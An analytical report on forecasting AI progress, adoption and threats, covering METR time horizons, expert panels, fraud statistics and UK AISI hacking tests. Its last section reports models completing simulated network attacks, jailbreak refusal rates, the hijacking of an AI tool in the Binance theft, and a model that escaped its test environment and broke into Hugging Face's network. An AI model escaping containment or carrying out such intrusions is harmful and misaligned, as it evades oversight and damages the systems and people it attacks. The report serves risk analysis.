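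When one AI attempted the same task repeatedly, its results varied less than METR's model assumes. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore means, more often than not, that an AI reliably solves some tasks of that length and reliably fails at others.

The reanalysis gives more reason to doubt long extrapolations. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length at the same rate beyond that. If week-long tasks are hardly harder for an AI than day-long ones, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability. If month-long tasks add a new difficulty, such as keeping a long project consistent, horizons could stall while models kept improving. A projected horizon of 180 working years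 extends the relationship between length and difficulty to tasks 12,000 times longer than any in the data.

Nguyen and Fithian also cite research outside software, where the time humans need for a task was a poor predictor of AI success in understanding video and in a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In fields like these, a time horizon would be little help in judging which jobs AI can do, even if it doubled regularly.

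### Errors in the human times

In the two sets that contain METR's longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 timed attempts. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, which probably makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed much longer are more likely to give up or fail.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis found the doubling time stable to within 10%. In that reanalysis, counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

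The doubling time is stable because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, its times for long tasks are too short and real growth is faster than it estimates. For instance, if METR's times were right for tasks of a few minutes but half as long as they should be for 27-hour tasks, the horizon would have doubled 9.9 times since GPT-4 instead of 8.9, and the doubling time would be 10% shorter.

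A larger uncertainty is whether to measure a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer or someone who already knows the project. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and METR's own staff took to fix software that the staff maintained. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, because they had to learn how the code worked. METR's time horizons are closer to the contractors' times, since the people it timed also came to each task without background knowledge. If the same ratio applied to the 27-hour horizon of today's best model, that horizon would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours when measured by the time of someone who already knew the project.

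### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. It uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on how well AI performs in their own staff's work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the one observed inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. The *AI 2027* scenario is further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

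Naam also estimates that the best AI of September 2026 had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These ratios are larger partly because the benchmark figure comes from a more capable model, so the factors of 33 and 41, which compare matched models, better measure how misleading the benchmarks are.

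One of the three objections he answers is that he used the wrong benchmark. Naam did not have METR measurements at 80% success for all the models he needed, so he converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. The conversion could easily be off, especially above the range where METR had enough tasks. But a 2.3-fold error, as large as the systematic error ErnestScribbler considered, would still leave a 14-fold gap at OpenAI.

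Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. But a lead at Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse in OpenAI's offices than their benchmark scores suggest. At most, the gap could be smaller at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, which Naam calls on it to release.

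The most serious objection is that people at work sometimes ask for the impossible, because the request is confused or the necessary data don't exist. METR confirmed that people could complete every task in its original set. If 10% of real requests are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. The effect on measured horizons can be estimated from the success curve in METR's 2025 study.

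| Share of requests that are impossible | 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon is shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |

If almost a fifth of requests were impossible, that alone could explain nearly the whole gap at OpenAI. If 20% were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon, however capable the AI. A comparison at 50% success would be much less sensitive to impossible requests and a better test of Naam's claim.

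Familiarity with the work could explain much of the remaining gap. METR found that outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long as a company's own staff. If the companies measure tasks by the time their own staff would need, adjusting for this would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2- and 7-fold. Naam's numbers are still relevant, because an employer deciding whether to hand a job to AI cares about the time its own staff would take, and about requests as people actually make them.

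A constant gap would matter little for 2030. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag behind the benchmark by a year and a half at the latest doubling rate, or three years at the original one. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. Neither familiarity nor a fixed share of impossible requests would explain this slower growth.

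Four months is a short period, though, and staff may have been giving the AI harder work as it improved. Kwa and colleagues found that growth was no slower on their messier tasks, but they acknowledged that their tests could have missed slower growth across the full range of software engineers' work. Another year of data from inside companies would be more informative than another benchmark.

If OpenAI's 12 minutes is the right starting point, the 80% horizon in real work would reach about 27 hours by the end of 2030 with a seven-month doubling time, or about 16 working months with a 3.6-month doubling time. On METR's benchmark, the 80% horizon is now about 5.4 hours if it is still a fifth of the 50% horizon. From that starting point, the same doubling times would give about four working months and 36 working years, respectively.

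## How widely AI will be used

More capable models change little in the economy until people use them. Analysts measure AI use by the number of people and firms using it, the working hours in which it helps, and the extra output it produces. These measures are growing at very different rates, so a projection of AI use in 2030 depends heavily on which measure it extends.

### Users, firms and working hours

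OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products. The number nearly tripled each year until October 2025, then grew by about 50% over the next 11 months. Growth in ChatGPT alone may have been slower in those months, because the earlier figures don't include OpenAI's other products.

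*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of American businesses use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months, according to the latest results of a Census Bureau survey. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

The Census figures are hard to project forward because the bureau keeps changing its question. It first asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts that share at 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Since October 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The latest figure, 25%, probably includes answers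 to that wording.

Small dips in such data can also mislead. In September 2025 a widely shared chart from the investment firm Apollo appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. Willison updated the chart and found that, among companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

Counting every firm equally gives a low figure for AI use, because large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

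Surveys also show that many more workers use AI occasionally than regularly. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports for Gallup that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. According to TechInformed, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 43% of workers used AI on the job in early 2026, for a total of 5.2% of all American work hours.

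The same group of economists asks workers how much time they save by using generative AI, which produces text, images or code. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts the savings at 2.2% of all work hours in early 2026. Given the share of work hours spent using AI, this means that an hour of use saves about 25 minutes, if workers judge their own time accurately.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Growth per year |
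|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly users | 800 million, October 2025 | 1.2 billion, September 2026 | 50% |
| US businesses using AI | 18%, end of 2025 | 25%, late 2026 | 39% |
| US work hours saved | 1.6%, early 2025 | 2.2%, early 2026 | 33% |
| US work hours spent using AI | 4.1%, November 2024 | 5.2%, early 2026 | 22% |

The last growth rate is the least certain, because 4.1% is the midpoint of an estimate that runs from 1.6% to 6.6%.

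### Why the number of users must level off

The number of users can't exceed the population. If OpenAI's weekly users grew by 50% a year, they would outnumber the people in the world during 2031. User numbers must therefore follow some kind of S-curve, but it is uncertain where the curve will level off.

The OpenAI figures aren't enough to settle that. A logistic curve fitted to the three values levels off at about 1.4 billion users, only a sixth above today's number. But ceilings estimated this way are often too low, and a rival's success could slow OpenAI's growth while total use of AI kept rising.

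For businesses the ceiling is clearer, since the share can't pass 100%. Three ways of extending last year's rise from 18% to 25% give very different results for the end of 2030:

| Assumption | US businesses using AI, end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Seven more percentage points each year | 53% |
| Logistic growth towards 100% | 64% |
| Growth of 39% a year | 93% |

On the exponential path, the share of businesses using AI passes 100% early in 2031. On the logistic path, it reaches 99% by 2040, when it would be a very poor measure of how much work AI does.

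Adoption is further along among individuals. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, 10 percentage points more than a year before. If everyone eventually uses it, the United States has passed the midpoint of its adoption curve, and the number of new users each year should now fall. Other countries have more room to grow. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that Europe is well behind the United States, partly because American firms more actively encourage their staff to use AI.

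The share of working time that users spend with AI can keep rising for much longer. AI is used by 43% of workers and in 5.2% of work hours, so the average user spends about 12% of working time with it, or just under five hours in a 40-hour week. If all workers used AI that much, the national share of work hours would be only 12%. To go higher, people would have to use AI for more of their work.

Workers could use AI for many more of their tasks. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they did with generative AI. Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but no single task had a rate above 70%, a pattern the economists call "widespread but shallow". They also found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, which suggests that people learn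 on one task and then try others. If so, people will keep using AI for more tasks for years after the number of users levels off.

Heavy users are still a small group. In a survey of 38,375 American adults in summer 2026, 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, *AI and Time at Work*, 2026). These workers accounted for more than half of all hours saved.

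The number of hours people can work is limited, but the amount of computing used in each hour is not. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10× a year. If users everywhere are increasing as fast as OpenAI's, demand per user is growing almost sevenfold a year. Epoch AI also finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in the past year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. An agent can work overnight unattended, so surveys of working time will miss a growing part of AI use.

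### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel makes forecasts

The most detailed forecasts of AI use come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

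Members answer five or six questions a month, estimating either the probability of an event or a number. For a number, they usually give three values: a median, a low value that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Each question states in advance what evidence will decide the answer. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the most accurate forecasters win prizes.

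The prizes depend on proper scoring rules, under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.24 by reporting 60%, but 0.33 by reporting 90%. The usual rule for the high value works similarly, with a penalty three times as large for each point the outcome lands above that value as for each point below.

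These rules can reward accuracy on a question about 2040 only after 2040. The panel therefore also includes questions about the near future, so that researchers can test whether people who forecast the next year well hold different views about the long run than less accurate forecasters do.

Nonresponse may have biased the results. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays particular attention to AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the mix of people invited, and the results hardly changed.

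### What the experts expect in 2030 and 2040

The median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. The table gives the growth rates implied by that forecast and three others.

| Median expert forecast | Starting value | 2030 | 2040 | Growth per year to 2030 | Growth per year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by AI | 4.1%, late 2024 | 18% | – | 27% | – |
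| US electricity used by AI | 1%, 2025 | 7% | 12% | 42% | 5.5% |
| Adults using AI for companionship daily | 6%, 2025 | 15% | 30% | 18% | 7% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27%, late 2024 | 20% | – | 105% | – |

The forecast that workers will use AI for 18% of work hours at the end of 2030 requires slightly faster growth than surveys have recorded so far. The share would have to grow 29% a year from 5.2%. If it keeps growing 22% a year, it will reach about 14%. The share would be about 18% if, for example, 70% of workers used AI for about a quarter of their time, or ten hours a week.

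A mistaken baseline may also have affected the answers. The survey gave panel members a starting value of 2%, but the economists who produced that estimate later revised it to the range centred on 4.1%. Anyone who estimated growth from 2% might have given a much higher number if they had seen the revision.

The experts expect growth in AI's share of electricity and in daily AI companionship to slow sharply after 2030. Some slowing is unavoidable for electricity, because AI's share would pass 100% in 2038 if it kept growing 42% a year. But daily use of AI companions could keep growing 18% a year and reach only 78% of adults by 2040. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% would give 53%. The experts' median forecast of 30% fits a curve that levels off at about a third of adults, which implies that most people will never want an AI companion every day.

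Medians for separate dates don't necessarily describe a path that any one expert believes. For work hours in 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a median of 9% or less and another quarter gave 30% or more. Those values imply growth of 14% and 39% a year. About half the variation came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's uncertainty.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

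The public expects slower adoption than the experts do. Its median forecast for work hours in 2030 is 10%, which implies growth of 16% a year, less than the recent rate. Superforecasters usually agree with the experts, but they were the most cautious group on driverless cars, expecting 8% of ride-hailing trips to be driverless in 2030, compared with the public's 12%. Among the experts, economists and employees of AI companies gave similar forecasts, although people often assume that economists are more sceptical.

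The three groups made similar forecasts of data centre capacity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts forecast 92 gigawatts of large data centres worldwide in 2030, superforecasters 86 and the public 83. The experts' figure implies growth of 17% a year from 2024, so they expect the use of AI at work to grow faster than the data centres that supply it. This is possible if computing keeps getting more efficient.

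An update in June 2026 showed that forecasts of AI's overall importance had risen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level for 2040 moved as follows:

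| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters revised their forecasts most and nearly caught up with the experts. Their median date for a model that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was already earlier than the experts', at 2028 compared with 2030. The public's was 2037. At the doubling rates METR has measured, a model could reach that level within months.

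The experts were more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined roughly as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Together, these estimates imply about a 20% chance by 2039. Someone with those beliefs would expect AI use to grow slowly in the 2030s.

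Some of those beliefs may now be out of date. The 2025 panel gave a 60% chance that AI would at least help solve a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040, and AI did so in 2026. Faster progress in mathematics won't necessarily speed up adoption at work, but experts who expected AGI in 2050 because they thought technical progress would be slow have reason to revise their forecasts of use too.

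### How much output the extra use produces

AI use can grow quickly without adding much output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this in software by following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools.

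Researchers studied tools that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who adopted all three produced more at every stage of production, but the increase was much smaller at the later stages.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
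| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

If these gains built up evenly from 2022 to 2026, commits grew 29% a year and releases 7%. A forecaster who extended the growth in commits to 2030 would greatly overestimate how much software reaches users.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. In their model, the output of one stage combines with human effort at the next:

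Y = (w·X^ρ + (1 − w)·H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the output of the later stage, X the output of the earlier one, H human effort and w the weight on X. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more X can make up for a shortage of H. The estimate is 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays the same, doubling X raises Y by 21%. Multiplying X by ten raises Y by 26%, which is almost the maximum.

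The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on most of the four marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

This evidence leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where AI may save the most money, and the economists could judge quality only indirectly. It also can't show what happens once AI takes over review and release. The human bottleneck was found with the tools people had by early 2026, and better agents could remove part of it by 2030.

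Surveys of firms also suggest that AI has had little effect so far. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year. In the Census survey that Tabarrok discusses, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed.

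By a rough calculation, if AI assists with 18% of work hours in 2030, as the experts forecast, and each hour of use still saves 25 minutes, workers will save about 7.5% of their time, compared with 2.2% in early 2026. If all the saved time went into useful production, output per hour would grow about 1.1 percentage points faster each year. If only a sixth of the gain survived, as happened between commits and releases, the boost would be about 0.2 points a year. The forecast for AI use is therefore compatible with both a large economic effect and one that would be hard to detect.

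### How quickly AI could spread into physical work

Physical work needs machines as well as software, and factories take time to build. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
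| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4× |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3× |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.3× |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.2× |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09× |

Production of humanoid robots is growing the fastest, but its trend is the least reliable. If it kept growing 4× a year, production would reach 16 million robots in 2030 and about 17 trillion in 2040, or 2,000 for every person alive today. Most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity, because the robots can do little useful work. Growth from such a small base may be a poor guide to demand from employers.

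Denain and Rivière ask how fast production could grow if humanoids became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Parts would limit production at first. A humanoid's joints need reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A basic design uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if humanoid makers bought them all. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries.

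Given those limits, they consider production of 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030, and 5 million to 10 million plausible. The lower range implies growth of about 2.5× to 2.8× a year from 2025, well below the recent rate. Past emergencies suggest that faster growth is possible. American fighter plane production grew 1.25× a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8× a year during it.

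Even at 3 million a year, the world would have built only about 5 million humanoids by the end of 2030, while billions of people do physical work. Humanoids are therefore unlikely to replace much manual labour by then, even if the software is ready. Driverless cars could spread sooner because they mostly use parts that carmakers already produce in large numbers.

If humanoid production grew 25% a year from 3 million in 2030, it would reach 28 million a year in 2040. At 50% growth, it would reach 173 million. Denain and Rivière leave out the possibility that robots will help build more robots, which they expect to become important only after the first few waves of production. This would have little effect on the total for 2030, but it could push growth above 50% a year in the following decade.

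## What projections of AI threats assume

Projections of harmful AI use rely on indirect evidence because nobody can survey criminals about their use of AI as economists survey workers. One method takes a known loss, such as the money people report losing to fraud, and compounds it at a chosen rate. Another measures what AI models can do in a test, such as breaking into a simulated network, and extends the trend. Where there is little to measure, officials and expert panels judge how likely an outcome is. None of these methods has yet produced a reliable growth rate for the harm AI causes.

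### Compounding fraud losses

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could raise American fraud losses to $40 billion in 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. For each of the 26 kinds of fraud that the FBI tracks, Deloitte's analysts scored how much generative AI could help the fraudster. They then chose growth rates for the different kinds, depending on whether criminals adopt the technology slowly or quickly. Deloitte gives the overall growth rate as 32% a year, although a rise from $12.3 billion to $40 billion over four years works out at 34% a year.

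The starting value is the biggest problem with the projection. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people who filed complaints reported losing $12.5 billion to internet crime of every kind in 2023. Deloitte's baseline is nearly equal to that total, most of which probably had nothing to do with generative AI. Quoting the projection as $40 billion of AI fraud therefore treats almost all online crime as AI crime.

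| Year | All losses reported to the FBI | Growth | Deloitte's path at 34% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | $12.3 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | $16.5 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | $22.2 billion |
| 2027 | – | – | $40 billion |

As a projection of total losses, this has been fairly accurate so far. If losses kept growing at their average rate since 2023, they would reach about $35 billion in 2027. To reach $40 billion, they would have to grow 38% a year.

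A forecast that ignored AI would have been about as accurate. Reported losses grew almost 40% a year before generative AI was widely available, from roughly $1 billion in 2015 to $10.3 billion in 2022. Extending that trend from 2023 gives about $45 billion in 2027. The close match between Deloitte's projection and the FBI's totals is therefore not evidence that AI is driving the losses.

Deloitte's projection has done much worse for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and ask for a payment. Deloitte estimated that AI-enabled losses from this fraud could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted AI aggressively. Total losses from the fraud grew by only 4% a year, from about $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.05 billion in 2025. To reach $11.5 billion by 2027, they would have to nearly double in each of the next two years.

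The largest losses in 2025 came from cryptocurrency investment scams, at $7.2 billion. Criminal organisations based in Southeast Asia run most of them and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. Scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, but forced labour and easy cryptocurrency payments could explain much of the growth without it.

### What the FBI counts as AI-related

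The FBI began labelling complaints as AI-related in 2025. That year it applied the label to 22,364 complaints (2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4% of the total). Deloitte's projection implies losses 25 times as high for the same year. The FBI has only one year of data, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

The label applies to any complaint that refers to AI, so it can miss scams that used AI and include scams that didn't. Victims of investment scams linked $632 million of their $8.6 billion in losses to AI, and the FBI concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But someone who bought shares in a fake AI company might mention AI even if the scammer never used it.

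As people learn to recognise AI, the number of recorded AI-enabled crimes will rise even if the actual number does not. Suppose losses from AI-enabled fraud grow 20% a year while the share that victims recognise as AI-enabled rises from 10% to 30% over two years. Recorded losses would then grow 108% a year, and a forecaster who compounded that rate to 2030 would be treating greater awareness as growth in fraud.

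Older categories have similar problems. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Changes in reporting or classification could explain as much of this 17-fold increase as a rise in crime does. Total complaints also rose 17% in 2025, based on figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so some of the growth in losses may come from more victims reporting them.

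Reported losses understate the harm from ransomware, which blocks access to a victim's computers until someone pays. The FBI's figure for 2025 was only $32 million because it normally excludes lost business, wages and equipment, and because some victims report no loss. AI could therefore make such attacks much more damaging with little effect on the reported total.

### The Binance theft

Sometimes AI's part in a crime is clear. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the company's finance chief and other colleagues.

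The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 is much harder to classify. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools, according to a November report by Futurism. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

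An analyst could measure AI's share of the $6.3 billion loss by estimating how much smaller the expected loss would have been without AI. That would be better than counting all of it on the grounds that the thieves exploited an AI tool, or none of it on the grounds that they did not need AI of their own. If the thieves had a 60% chance of getting in some other way, AI would account for the other 40%, or $2.5 billion. Nobody knows the true probability, but it was probably not small, since the FBI also held North Korea responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025.

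A single decision of this kind can obscure a trend. If the FBI's series included the full Binance loss, AI-related losses would grow at least eightfold in 2026 even if other losses stayed the same. If 2027 had no similar loss, AI crime would then appear to fall sharply.

The theft also shows how a company that gives an AI tool access to its systems creates a new way for attackers to get in, regardless of how capable the attackers' own AI is. This exposure could keep growing as more businesses adopt AI, even if models stopped improving.

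### Extending the trend in hacking tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, avoids the problem of counting crimes by measuring what models can do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, applies the time-horizon method to hacking. The tasks were self-contained, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

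They then calculated each model's horizon at 80% success, allowing at most 2.5 million tokens per task. The horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, did a similar study with ten security professionals but calculated horizons at 50% success, according to The Decoder.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8× |
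| AISI, February 2026, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |

If the horizon doubled every eight months from 16 minutes in autumn 2025, it would reach about 63 hours by the end of 2030. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 2,900 hours, or almost a year and a half of full-time work. AISI does not present its curve as a prediction. Two later models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both of AISI's trends, and AISI could not tell whether the horizon had begun to grow faster or had made a single jump.

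The tasks were also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had set a low token limit to keep results comparable, and without that limit success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model completed the range called The Last Ones for the first time, carrying out a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported success on a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

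Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a cyber range called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

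Going from no successes to complete success within a few models is strong evidence of fast progress, but it doesn't provide a growth rate to extend to 2030. The conditions also favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

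### From capability to harm

A capability turns into harm when someone who wants to misuse a model has access to it, overcomes the practical obstacles and gets past the target's defences. A simple way to write the expected harm is

H = A × p × L

where A is the number of attempts, p the share that succeed and L the average loss from a success. Access and intent mostly determine A, while obstacles and defences mostly determine p. Suppose the length of hacking tasks grows sixfold in a year, but the number of attempts only doubles, their success rate rises from 10% to 12% and the average loss stays the same. Harm then grows 2.4-fold.

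Harm can also grow faster than capability. If an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and a model has a 90% chance of completing each step and cannot retry a failed one, it will finish 3% of attacks. If its chance at each step rises to 99%, it will finish 73%. This modest improvement in reliability would produce 21 times as many successful attacks from the same number of attempts, so years of little harm are weak evidence that the next year will be similar.

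OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that used jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is worse at hacking, refused 59%. But an attacker can try again, and if ten attempts on Astra were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded, although OpenAI also monitors high-risk users and refuses them a wider range of requests.

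Attackers can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and remove the safeguards themselves. AISI finds that recent open models are four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, an open model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027, and safeguards on closed models will have delayed attackers by a few months.

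The number of people who want to do harm doesn't double at a regular rate. Better tools may attract people who previously lacked the skill, but they don't make everyone with access want to steal or kill. Harm may also occur without intent. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A projection based on the number of criminals would miss accidents like this.

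Tests can overstate what attackers would achieve against defended targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved every challenge in network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the success rate at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. An attacker facing an alert security team needs both kinds of skill, so slow progress in evasion could limit how quickly the threat grows.

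Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This is some evidence against the view, supported by AISI's results, that the model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy followed many good security practices, but defenders of a real power company could do more, including disconnecting a machine when they notice an intruder.

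AI also helps defenders, who have used recent models to find flaws in their own software. If they fix a flaw in time, attackers can't use it. Whether harm rises therefore depends partly on whether organisations install fixes faster than criminals exploit the flaws, which trends in model capability don't measure.

### Official assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tries to account for attackers and defences. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It didn't say by how much, so a rise of either 5% or 500% would have been consistent with its forecast.

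The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, uses the same kind of language, with each phrase standing for a range of probabilities. It says there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming security measures lag behind or don't change. It also predicts a divide between organisations that keep up with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that don't, and warns that AI tools connected to company systems will give attackers a new way in, which is close to what happened at Binance.

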